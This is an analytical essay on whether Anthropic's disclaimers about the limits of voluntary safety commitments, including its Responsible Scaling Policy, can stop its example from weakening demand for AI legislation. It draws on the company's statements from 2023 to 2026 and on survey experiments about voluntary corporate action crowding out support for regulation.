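# Can an AI company's warnings that voluntary commitments are not enough stop its example from legitimizing self-regulation?

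## The worry, the reply, and what it would take for the reply to succeed

Anthropic is a US artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for managing catastrophic risks from those models, such as one of them helping someone build a biological weapon. The policy consists of voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that a company has no legal duty to make and can change or drop. Critics worry that a company that keeps such promises well makes self-regulation look adequate, and so delays or weakens law. Anthropic can reply with a disclaimer, a company's own statement that voluntary commitments, including its own, are not enough. It has said since 2023 that its policy is no substitute for regulation.

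### The policy and its purpose

The RSP is built on if-then commitments, which require Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model gains certain dangerous capabilities. In the original version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A chess program is at ASL-1. Anthropic placed its own 2023 models at ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but gave an attacker little that a search engine could not. ASL-3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited degree. If the models' capabilities outpaced the safeguards, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up.

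Anthropic has since acted on one of these conditions. In May 2025 it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs for help with chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The company dropped the implied pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, but kept the if-then structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still maps capability thresholds to safeguards.

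Anthropic wanted others to copy its RSP. In 2023 it hoped the policy would offer "useful inspiration to policymakers" and to other companies, and it later explained that it had wanted policies like the RSP to become industry standards or inform law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in the practice.

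Other companies did follow Anthropic's example. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted a frontier AI framework. In these published documents, developers of the most capable models say how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic intended the RSP to influence people by example, and the worry is that lawmakers will wrongly conclude from that example that voluntary commitments are enough.

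### The worry as a causal chain

The worry is that lawmakers will see a company behave well without being legally required to and infer that self-regulation works. They might then delay legislation, weaken it, or pass none.

The inference in the middle generalizes twice, from one company to a whole industry and from past conduct to future conduct. Anthropic's own policy contains grounds for rejecting both steps. Anthropic writes there that the overall level of risk depends on what several developers do, so its own care cannot make a careless rival safe. The July text is also the ninth version in under three years, and Anthropic's board could change the policy again after a lawmaker has relied on it.

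Supporters of RSPs saw the danger as early as opponents did. Karnofsky (2023) had been working to get such policies adopted, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. In *We're Not Ready*, he warned that governments "may refrain from regulation, or simply enshrine RSPs into regulation" when they ought to do something more ambitious. Campos (2023) argued in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* that the policies gave a "rosy and misleading picture" of the risks and let companies promise more than they delivered. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Karpf (2026) raised the issue again, asking in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether AI companies should be allowed to "police and regulate" themselves at all.

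The worry is that law is later or weaker than it would have been if no company had set a good example. This is hard to test because no one can observe what legislators would have done otherwise, and slow legislation alone proves little. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that government action on AI safety had been slow and blamed a political climate that favored competitiveness and growth. That explanation is convenient for Anthropic, but it may well be correct. If it is, Congress would have been slow even without a Responsible Scaling Policy to reassure it.

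By August 2026, three states had enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks and Congress was considering a range of bills, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. In the United States, then, the worries that still matter most are that self-regulation delays legislation or weakens it.

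### Substitute, floor and ceiling

Lawmakers can interpret the same good conduct in different ways. Suppose three lawmakers hear that a company tests every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and holds back any model that fails.

A committee chair might shelve a bill on mandatory testing because the leading company already tests. She would be adopting the substitute reading, on which voluntary conduct is a reason not to legislate.

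A colleague takes the company's tests as proof that testing is feasible. He drafts a bill that requires every developer to run at least those tests, with government inspectors and fines. This is the floor reading, in which voluntary conduct is the minimum that the law should require.

Another member drafts a bill that makes the tests compulsory but removes the provision for inspectors. This member takes the ceiling reading, on which the law should require no more than the most careful company already does voluntarily.

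Both the floor and the ceiling reading lead to codification, which turns a voluntary company practice into a legal duty. A statute that copies company practice therefore shows that the legislature rejected the substitute reading, but not whether it treated the practice as a floor or a ceiling. To tell which, one has to look at what lawmakers added to the practice, or considered adding and then dropped.

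Anthropic hoped its example would inform law, so its disclaimer has to rule out the substitute and ceiling readings while leaving the floor reading intact. The statement "voluntary commitments are not enough" rules out only the substitute reading, because a legislature could accept it and still enact the RSP word for word and nothing more. To rule out the ceiling reading, the company must add that the law should be stricter than its own commitments. Karnofsky made both points in 2023, when he wrote that RSPs alone would not contain the risks and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

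Campos proposed building the disclaimer into the policies by renaming them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and opening each one with a notice that the company cannot show its commitments to be sufficient and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. Each would also point to a separate document setting out the rules that the company believes would be sufficient. The pointer matters as much as the notice, because a lawmaker who learns only that a policy falls short still does not know what to enact. Anthropic's current RSP does part of this. It sets the company's own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone, so readers can see the gap between them.

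Karnofsky thought the danger was small in any case. He argued that if the public strongly supports tough regulation, lawmakers will treat the industry's own standards as a minimum, and that if it doesn't, an industry standard that includes conditional pauses is much better than nothing. But he takes political support as given. The legitimization worry is that good conduct by companies lowers that support, which could move a country from his first situation to his second. Experiments could test whether good conduct has this effect.

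### Four conditions for the reply

Anthropic's reply is that the company itself tells lawmakers not to draw the reassuring inference. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* included the statement that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient". For such statements to undo the effect of the company's example, four things must all be true:

1. The disclaimer is clear.
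2. It reaches lawmakers.
3. They believe it.
4. It changes what they do.

A company warns clearly when it denies the specific inference that causes the harm. "We welcome thoughtful regulation" is not clear enough, because a lawmaker can agree with it and still think that companies are handling matters well for now.

A separate problem is that news of a company's good conduct and news of its warning that voluntary commitments are not enough can reach different people. On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an essay that proposed principles for federal legislation and also described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. CNN's headline, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), was about one of those steps. Anyone who read only the headline learned that an AI company was restraining itself. A day later, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to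 Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the *National Review*, led with the call for federal legislation. Busy legislators and their staff may see only one of these stories, or neither.

A lawmaker may not believe the disclaimer, either because they doubt that the company means it or because they think the company is sincere but mistaken. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower race, which gives a sceptic some reason for doubt. But a person can reach the disclaimer's conclusion without trusting Amodei, as Karpf does. He thinks a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share is a recipe for the worst outcomes.

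The reply also depends on how lawmakers act. Terry reports that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", which suggests that people can hear the warning without acting on it. But the reply can succeed even if Congress doesn't legislate. A legislator may accept that the RSP is inadequate and still vote against a bill because she dislikes its terms or cares more about competition with China. In that case the disclaimer has worked, and something else is blocking the law. The right test is whether lawmakers do what they would have done if the reassuring example had never existed.

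### What "defeating" the worry can mean

Suppose that 60 out of 100 legislators would vote for a strong bill if there were no careful AI company, but only 45 would after watching one. A disclaimer that brings the number back to 60 has removed the effect of the company's example, while one that brings it to 50 has only reduced it.

Because all four conditions must hold, it is easier for the disclaimer to reduce the damage than to remove it. If each condition holds for 70 percent of the legislators who met the one before, the disclaimer works on 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent, of the 15 whom the company's example had put off. Three or four of them return, and support rises from 45 to about 49. Most of the damage remains in this example, even though each condition holds for most of the legislators who reach it.

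The reply can also aim only to clear the company of blame. In that case, support might stay at 45, but Anthropic gave a plain warning and lawmakers chose to disregard it. Karnofsky's defense of RSPs is partly of this kind. He saw something wrong with fighting an improvement merely because other people might mistake it for a full solution. A critic can answer that a company that foresees the mistake, and profits from the delay, owes the public more than a warning. Whoever is right, settling who is to blame doesn't strengthen the law. Anthropic may have spoken honestly without its warning having any effect.

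### Three questions for official documents

Lawmakers record their reasoning in the findings of bills, committee analyses, veto messages and ministerial statements. To judge what such a document can contribute, a reader has to consider together whether the lawmakers cite voluntary conduct by companies, whether they cite a company's disclaimer, and what they conclude about the need for law.

| Cites voluntary conduct | Cites the disclaimer | Conclusion | What this suggests |
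|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No law, or nothing beyond current practice | The worry is borne out, and the disclaimer did not register |
| Yes | No | Law should require at least current practice | A floor reading, with no sign that the disclaimer helped |
| Yes | Yes | Law should go beyond current practice | The best documentary evidence for the reply |
| Yes | Yes | No law, or nothing beyond current practice | The disclaimer arrived, but failed on belief or on action |

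In such records, officials give the reasons they are willing to defend in public, which may differ from the ones that moved them. The records will also tend to understate the worry, because where voluntary commitments are fully accepted as a substitute for legislation, nobody drafts a bill, so there is no committee analysis to consult.

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on its website in September, the writers ask all frontier AI laboratories to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for pacing development. They request voluntary conduct, whereas other documents cite it as an achievement. They also say they "do not view this as a replacement" for action by states, the federal government or international bodies, a disclaimer that here comes from the government side. The letter is evidence against reading voluntary commitments as a substitute for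 law. It would support Anthropic's reply only if the company's warnings had helped persuade the writers, and the reason they give for their request is the speed of AI development.

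## What Anthropic has said about the limits of voluntary commitments

Anthropic has given three kinds of warning about voluntary commitments, which differ in strength. The mildest is that voluntary action by AI companies in general is not enough. A lawmaker can agree with that and still make an exception for Anthropic, whose conduct looks better than most. The company has a harder time saying that its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) falls short, because that undermines the most readily available model for a modest law. The warning most useful to a legislator names a particular law that should pass. Even then, the company may be asking for little, since a company can campaign for a law that only requires what it already does. What Anthropic asked governments to require therefore matters as much as how plainly it admitted the limits of voluntary commitments.

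### The record from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's chief executive was asking for binding rules before the RSP existed. On July 21, 2023, Anthropic and six other AI companies announced voluntary safety commitments with the White House. Four days later, Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that legislation could go further by requiring all models to pass safety tests before deployment. He compared powerful models to cars and airplanes, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, oversee the testing. He accepted that strict standards might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary. He also said that good conduct by some companies would not be enough, because even if Anthropic and other responsible developers controlled the risks, bad actors could build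 their own models, steal one, or repurpose a powerful open-source one.

The law firm Akin Gump published *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023) on the day of the hearing. Its opening summary gives a weaker version of Amodei's position. It mentions his call for testing the most powerful AIs, with government funding, but not his view that models should have to pass the tests.

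The RSP followed in September. In November, at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Amodei told officials that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want Anthropic's own policy "literally written into laws", because it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. He hoped that governments would take the best elements of each company's policy and turn them into testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight. His remarks rule out reading RSPs as a substitute for regulation, but they do not entirely rule out reading them as a ceiling on it. A law assembled from the best parts of several companies' policies would be stricter than any one of them, but it might require only what some company already does.

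Days later, Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) repeated the company's hope that the RSP would guide other developers and serve as a prototype for regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative to regulation". This denial is clear but easy to miss, because it appears in parentheses halfway through a post about three policy events.

In an October 2024 post on targeted regulation, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months. It pointed out that the public could not verify whether any company was keeping to its policy, and asked for laws requiring developers to publish such policies.

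Amodei was blunter the next month, at a San Francisco summit hosted by the US Departments of Commerce and State. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024), he called for mandatory testing before release, for Anthropic and other companies. He counted Anthropic's RSP among the industry's self-imposed guidelines and said nothing ensured that companies followed them: "They just said they will." He said public attention and conscientious employees had created some pressure, but added, "I do ultimately think it won't be enough."

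This statement answers the worry about legitimizing self-regulation more directly than his others, because he told a summit hosted by government departments that nobody could check a company's good record. He also asked for care and flexibility in writing the rules, which a cautious official could use to justify caution.

In June 2025 the company asked for less, when Amodei's guest essay in the *New York Times* called for a federal transparency standard requiring developers of the most capable models to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks. He acknowledged that leading companies already did something like this voluntarily, but argued for a legal duty because their incentives could change as models grew more powerful. This is a real disclaimer, because it rests on the fragility of voluntary conduct. But his proposal would largely have codified existing practice, so a lawmaker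 who took the ceiling reading could have supported it without changing her mind.

The demand for binding tests returned on June 10, 2026, when Anthropic released a legislative proposal alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Safety advocates, Anthropic included, had until then concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on jobs. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible," he wrote. The new proposal has five elements:

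- A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
- The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. This power would cover only those four risks, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.
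- The testers could work for a government agency, on the pattern of the Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.
- They would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

This goes well past current voluntary practice, because no company's framework lets anyone outside the company stop a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the company's ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. These ideas are the clearest evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants the law to require no more than its own policy does.

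Amodei asked in 2023 for tests that models would have to pass, settled for disclosure in 2025 and went back to binding tests in 2026, so his requests did not grow steadily stronger. In his essay, he gives two reasons for asking only for disclosure in 2025. Policymakers were hard to persuade while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. Nobody yet knew what form the risks would take either, so an early law could have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Both reasons are plausible, but the essay does not mention that he had recommended mandatory tests to the Senate three years earlier. The timing mattered because state legislators were writing frontier AI laws in 2025, when Anthropic was asking for the least.

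### What a reader of the policy alone would find

Nearly all of these statements come from testimony, speeches, posts and essays. The RSP has different readers. Legislative staff who want to know what a careful company does, and perhaps to borrow its wording, would read it first.

In the first version, Anthropic did not say that the policy was insufficient or no substitute for law, but it was candid about how immature the science was. It compared the work to building an airplane while flying it, did not expect its tests for dangerous capabilities to be comprehensive, and suggested that external audits should back up its safeguards at a later safety level. It did not state the separate problem that a company can abandon a promise, which readers had to infer from a section on how the board could amend the policy.

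The next major version sounded more confident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeats the sentence. This comes close to claiming that the policy is sufficient, at least for Anthropic's own models. The company also called its approach "exportable" and a "proof of concept", and hoped to inform regulators about possible best practices. The 2025 version took effect in March, sixteen months after Bletchley, and still did not include Amodei's line about substitutes and prototypes.

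The nearest thing to it in the 2025 version is footnote 17. There Anthropic says that if a rival reached a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, it might lower its own, since its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation. This is a significant admission that one reckless competitor could undo the policy and that only government could then repair the damage. But the footnote describes a hypothetical situation, and few people read the footnotes of a corporate policy.

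Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, comes much closer to a disclaimer. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary in the first sentence and explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The gap between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry widens as models become more dangerous. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard continuously. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that developers show that their models would not significantly help even users backed by a leading state cause a catastrophe. Its own plan at that level includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and outside review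 of its risk reports. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee safety alone.

Anthropic also writes there that the best arrangement is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. National regulation is one form this could take. The company suggests that in the shorter run, auditors and standards bodies might fill this role through voluntary mechanisms. The disclaimer in this version is therefore mainly about the limits of acting alone, and a reader could finish the main text believing that the solution was a better industry agreement. The main text does not mention the detailed proposal for a law that Anthropic had published only four weeks earlier.

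One procedural rule could lead Anthropic to repeat the warning. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must describe in its public risk report what it did to encourage appropriate regulation. A lawmaker who read the report would at least see the admission of danger and the call for law in the same document.

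### Anthropic's wording against Campos's

Simeon Campos proposed a notice for the top of every RSP and drafted its wording, which gives a standard for judging these texts. Companies would say that they made the commitments unilaterally, "in a racing environment", and that the commitments help, but admit that "we can't show they are sufficient to manage catastrophic risks". No company would object to saying that the commitments help, but the versions differ on the other points.

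| Campos's proposal | Anthropic, 2023 policy | Anthropic, 2025 policy | Anthropic, 2026 policy | Speeches, posts and essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" | No | No | Old title, but "voluntary" in the first sentence | Amodei calls them voluntary and self-imposed (2024) |
| Say that companies make them alone and during a race | No | Only in a footnote about rivals | Yes, at length | Yes |
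| Admit that they may not be sufficient | Only that the tests are immature | No; promises "acceptable" risk | Yes, for the most advanced models | Yes, most plainly in November 2024 |
| Tell governments not to adopt them as policy | No | No; hopes to inform regulators | No | Partly: not "literally written into laws" (2023) |
| Point to public policy that would suffice | No | No | Recommendations for industry, but no specific law | A legislative proposal (2026) |

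Anthropic has moved a long way toward Campos's position on most of these points. He also proposed that companies promise to follow stricter measures if their competitors do the same. The 2026 policy's appendix on competitors includes commitments of this sort, although Campos wanted them to come with reliable enforcement and government approval.

No version of the policy tells governments not to adopt it. The omission seems deliberate, because Anthropic wants its policy to shape the law. In February 2026, it noted that governments had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, and wrote that encouraging such transparency "was exactly what our RSP had set out to do". A company cannot offer its policy as a prototype for regulation and also open it with a warning that regulators should not adopt it.

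Campos asked because he expected companies to push weak versions of RSPs. He thought policymakers would struggle to tell a weak version from an ambitious one, because the difference lies in technical details and the policies don't quantify the risk. A reader of his essay objected that putting RSPs into law now would make stronger regulation easier to pass later, since AI's growing economic importance would create more chances to legislate. Which of them is right depends largely on when dangerous models arrive. Legislators can strengthen a modest first law if those models are many years away, but it may be the only law in force if they arrive within a few years.

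Campos's wording is probably too strong. It would rule out treating the policy as a floor for regulation as well as a ceiling, and a law that starts from company practice and adds inspectors and penalties is better than no law. It would be better for Anthropic to say that governments should require more than the policy contains, and to link to its legislative proposal. The company would give up almost nothing by adding this, so its absence from the July 2026 text is hard to explain.

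Even with the link, Anthropic would only partly meet Campos's last condition, because he asked for policies that the company believes would be sufficient. Amodei presents the 2026 proposal as right for the dangers now emerging, but adds that more aggressive measures may become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if AI systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material. So nobody at Anthropic has yet published a proposed law that the company says would be enough.

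Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose work with the evaluation group ARC Evals inspired Anthropic's first RSP, took a more favorable view of such policies in October 2023. He thought good ones could greatly reduce risk and would make effective regulation more likely, partly because they give outsiders something definite to criticize. But he did not consider them a replacement for regulation, because not every developer would adopt them, oversight would probably be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. Christiano therefore agreed with Campos that RSPs were insufficient but disagreed about their effect on lawmakers. He said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder, so his support depended on a factual belief about politics that could turn out to be wrong.

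### Statements that pull the other way

Alongside its disclaimers, Anthropic has spoken more reassuringly of a "race to the top". Amodei told senators in July 2023 that the safety measures in Claude 2, then the company's newest model, contributed to such a race. He ended his Bletchley remarks by encouraging a race to the top among both companies and countries, and Anthropic closed its post on the summit the same way. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for policies like its own and said that it "would like to see all frontier developers adopt such policies".

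None of this contradicts the call for regulation. A race to the top could produce good practices that a law then makes compulsory. But it also gives reluctant lawmakers a reason to wait, because legislation looks less urgent if competition is already raising standards. When the Bletchley remarks appeared online, one commenter was glad that Amodei had explicitly called RSPs a prototype for regulation, but thought the speech amounted to letting companies develop safety measures and race to the top. A single comment is weak evidence about legislators, but it shows that a reader can notice the disclaimer and still come away with the reassuring message.

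The tension was sharper in early 2025, when Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank whose events draw people who work in and around government, to about 150 people in the hall and 350 more online. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the council's president asked how he would answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was all marketing. Amodei pointed to the RSP, said that other companies had followed within months, and contrasted Anthropic's behavior with theirs. "So far, fingers crossed," he said, "I think our commitments have held up pretty well."

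It was a fair answer to the question, and the contrast with other companies implies that voluntary commitments are unreliable across the industry. But he was offering his company's record as a reason for trust, on his own word, only a few months after saying that nothing verified whether companies followed their plans. A disclaimer is supposed to keep people from inferring that a company can be trusted from its own account of its record.

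*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee that accompanied the February 2026 revision, describes a similar problem with the policy itself. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and that the text had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or committing itself irrevocably. If people who followed the company closely could miss the policy's warning about its own limits, busy legislators could too.

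In a footnote to his June 2026 essay, Amodei makes a frank admission about the RSP. He writes that when Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, it is very likely that 95 percent of the effort goes to requirements that matter little and that some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He uses this to warn about legislation, which is much harder to correct than a voluntary framework. The point is reasonable, and it helps explain why he wants regulators to judge test results instead of enforcing a fixed checklist. But a legislator who prefers to leave safety to the companies could quote the same footnote in support.

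## Experiments on whether voluntary action lowers demand for law

Karnofsky's defense of RSPs took public support for tough regulation as given. Researchers have tested, mostly on environmental problems, whether good conduct by companies lowers that support. They were looking for crowding out, in which a weaker measure reduces support for a stronger one.

Three Stanford professors, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, ran the most direct test in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). They argued that companies can use modest voluntary programs to head off stricter law, a form of influence that had been studied much less than lobbying. In an article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explained that companies that act first signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are trying to solve the problem themselves, so burdensome rules are unnecessary.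 He was describing a deliberate strategy, but a company that sincerely wants regulation sends the same signal when it behaves well.

### Half an industry and a whole one

The researchers asked about six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Their samples included 1,708 members of the public and 923 US government officials. Respondents first answered a baseline question about their support for a strict government rule. They then considered scenarios in which companies had already acted voluntarily. The scenarios varied in breadth (half or all of the companies in the industry took part) and depth (the companies did a little or a lot).

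Officials' support for strict rules started at 39 on a 100-point scale. It fell by 11 points when every company took deep action and by 9 when every company took shallow action. When only half the companies took part, the researchers detected no effect. They also ran an experiment on environmental activists with help from the conservation group Audubon. Modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The result for activists matters because legislators often need outside pressure before they act, and activists supply much of it.

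The small difference between 9 and 11 points is worrying, because it means that shallow voluntary action reduced officials' support for the law about four-fifths as much as substantial action did. If companies voluntarily do most of what a law would require, officials have a good reason to want the law less, since it would achieve less. That could account for much of the 11-point fall, but it is a poor explanation for the 9-point fall, because shallow action leaves most of the problem in place.

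Malhotra and colleagues then asked another 608 officials about levels of participation between half and all. Support for strict rules fell by about 1 point when 55 percent of companies took part, 5 points at 75 percent, 8 at 95 percent and 13 at 100 percent. The last 5 percent of companies reduced support by 5 points, as much as the first 75 percent did. In a sample of this size, the differences between neighboring figures could be partly noise, but the overall trend is hard to dismiss.

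A likely explanation is that a holdout gives officials a reason to legislate, because only a law can bind a company that refuses to volunteer. Once the last holdout joins, that reason is gone, even if none of the companies is doing much.

These figures measure strength of support, so an 11-point fall does not mean 11 officials in 100 would change their votes. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and most of the officials worked in local government. A member of Congress deciding on a real bill would hear from lobbyists, party leaders, and critics of the industry, any of whom could outweigh a company's good example.

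### From one careful company to an industry standard

Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI companies, so this section relies on the environmental results. They suggest that Anthropic's example did little harm at first. When Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023, it was one of perhaps a dozen leading developers, or about 8 percent of the industry. The officials' support did not detectably fall even when half the industry took part.

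But 11 other companies now have frameworks, by Williams and Freund's count. How close that is to full participation depends on which companies a lawmaker counts as part of the industry. The table shows how many companies the industry would have to include for the 12 with frameworks to match each participation level in the follow-up experiment.

| Share of companies taking part | Fall in officials' support for strict rules | Size of industry if 12 companies take part |
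|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 1 point | 22 companies |
| 75% | 5 points | 16 companies |
| 95% | 8 points | About 13 companies |
| 100% | 13 points | 12 companies |

A lawmaker who thinks only of the best-known developers may conclude that everyone in the industry has a safety framework. One who also counts the startups and foreign laboratories without a framework will see several holdouts. If AI resembles the environmental cases, the first lawmaker will feel much less need for a strict law than the second. Anthropic's success in spreading its policy may therefore further lower demand for law, even though the company warns that voluntary commitments are not enough.

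Officials in the experiment reacted to shallow action almost as strongly as to deep action, so frameworks weaker than Anthropic's could reassure them nearly as well. For the same reason, Anthropic would gain little by making its own policy less ambitious so that it seems less reassuring. It would lose the safety benefits, and lawmakers would probably be about as complacent as before.

Anthropic's disclaimers can address depth, by warning that its own policy is too weak, or breadth, by warning that some developers have no adequate policy. The officials cared far more about breadth, so warnings about it may do more to sustain demand for law than an admission that Anthropic's own tests are immature. This is a conjecture, because Malhotra and colleagues did not test warnings of any kind. Amodei's 2023 warning to senators about bad actors concerned breadth, as does the passage in Anthropic's 2026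 policy on developers with the weakest protections.

A single careful company could matter more than its 8 percent share suggests, partly because real lawmakers rarely know how many companies are taking part. Officials in the experiment learned this from the scenario. Real lawmakers may know a lot about one prominent company and nothing about the rest, and assume that the others behave similarly.

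The second is credibility. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, ran a survey experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland before a national referendum on how the state should regulate companies' conduct abroad. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. This is compatible with the American finding that depth hardly mattered, because people can fully believe a company that promises very little. In AI, Anthropic's reputation for care might make the whole industry's frameworks look more trustworthy, while the other companies' participation supplies the breadth.

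### Laws that copy company practice and laws that go beyond it

Company action can also raise support for legislation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) begins with two rival predictions about what happens when companies adopt a politically contested practice, such as sustainable forestry. People might conclude that the private sector is managing the problem and a law is unnecessary, or the companies' decision might alert them to a problem that needs regulating. The American Bar Foundation's description of the project behind the research, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, gives the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens, which might make its customers more or less willing to support a law against cages.

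In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that announcements of this kind can increase public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. They suggested that legislators use companies' endorsements in public information campaigns.

This finding and the Stanford results can both be true because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler measured support for laws that would make the companies' own practice compulsory, while Malhotra and colleagues measured support for rules stricter than that practice. When a company gives up eggs from caged hens, it shows that farmers can manage without cages, which makes a ban on cages look reasonable. The same decision may also make a much stricter animal welfare law look excessive.

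If this explanation is right, voluntary action makes a legislature that would have done nothing more likely to write current practice into law, and one that would have gone further less likely to go beyond it. Lawmakers could then treat current practice as a ceiling on regulation without anyone arguing that they should. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for disclosure would become easier to pass, and its 2026 proposal for binding tests would become harder.

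No experiment has tested this directly by telling people what companies do and then asking the same people about both kinds of law. The differences between the studies could have other causes, including the choice of issues. Cage-free eggs are easy for customers to understand, and a company either sells them or doesn't. An AI safety framework is a long technical document, so people may find it harder to picture a law that copied it.

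### How the effect depends on politics

Dana and Nadler's finding that political orientation matters fits later work in Switzerland. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) surveyed 2,112 voting-age citizens about either plastic packaging in shops or carbon emissions from imported cars. Some read only a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about companies' voluntary efforts, such as a promise by retailers to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5 percent of the plastic waste from Swiss households.

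People on the left, and those who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of government intervention after reading about the companies' efforts. Support rose slightly on the right, but the change could have been due to chance. Kolcava suggests that right-leaning respondents may have seen the voluntary efforts as a basis for a minimum legal standard, which is the floor reading. The left had more support to lose, and the right may have found regulation more acceptable once businesses had adopted the goal themselves.

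Beliefs about how companies and governments get along could help explain such differences. In a survey of 1,677 Swiss adults, Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, found that people who saw companies and government as partners tended to favor self-regulation. Those who thought that one side obstructed the other wanted either companies or the state to take charge. This correlation does not show that the beliefs caused the preferences, but it suggests that the same news about a company could lead one reader to see voluntary action as a substitute for law and leave another unmoved.

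Legislators may respond differently from the public. For *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, Druckman and Valdes (2018) invited the state legislators of every state except New York and California, which had already passed large minimum wage increases, to take a survey in the summer of 2016. They received 663 responses, a rate of 9 percent, and roughly a quarter came from staff members.

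Each respondent read a sample email from a constituent who wanted the state to raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour. In one version, the constituent had joined a campaign to contact state representatives. In another, the constituent planned to join a boycott of local businesses that paid less, and also asked for the legislator's help. A control version mentioned a campaign group but not what the group was doing.

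Legislators responded less favorably to the boycott email than to the one about contacting representatives. The average legislator had an estimated 66 percent chance of being at least somewhat likely to reply to the boycott email, compared with 79 percent for the other. For sponsoring a bill, the figures were 15 and 20 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Responses differed sharply by party. Republicans had an 80 percent chance of being very unlikely to sponsor a bill after the boycott email, compared with 52 percent after the other one. Democrats were, if anything, more willing to sponsor a bill after the boycott email.

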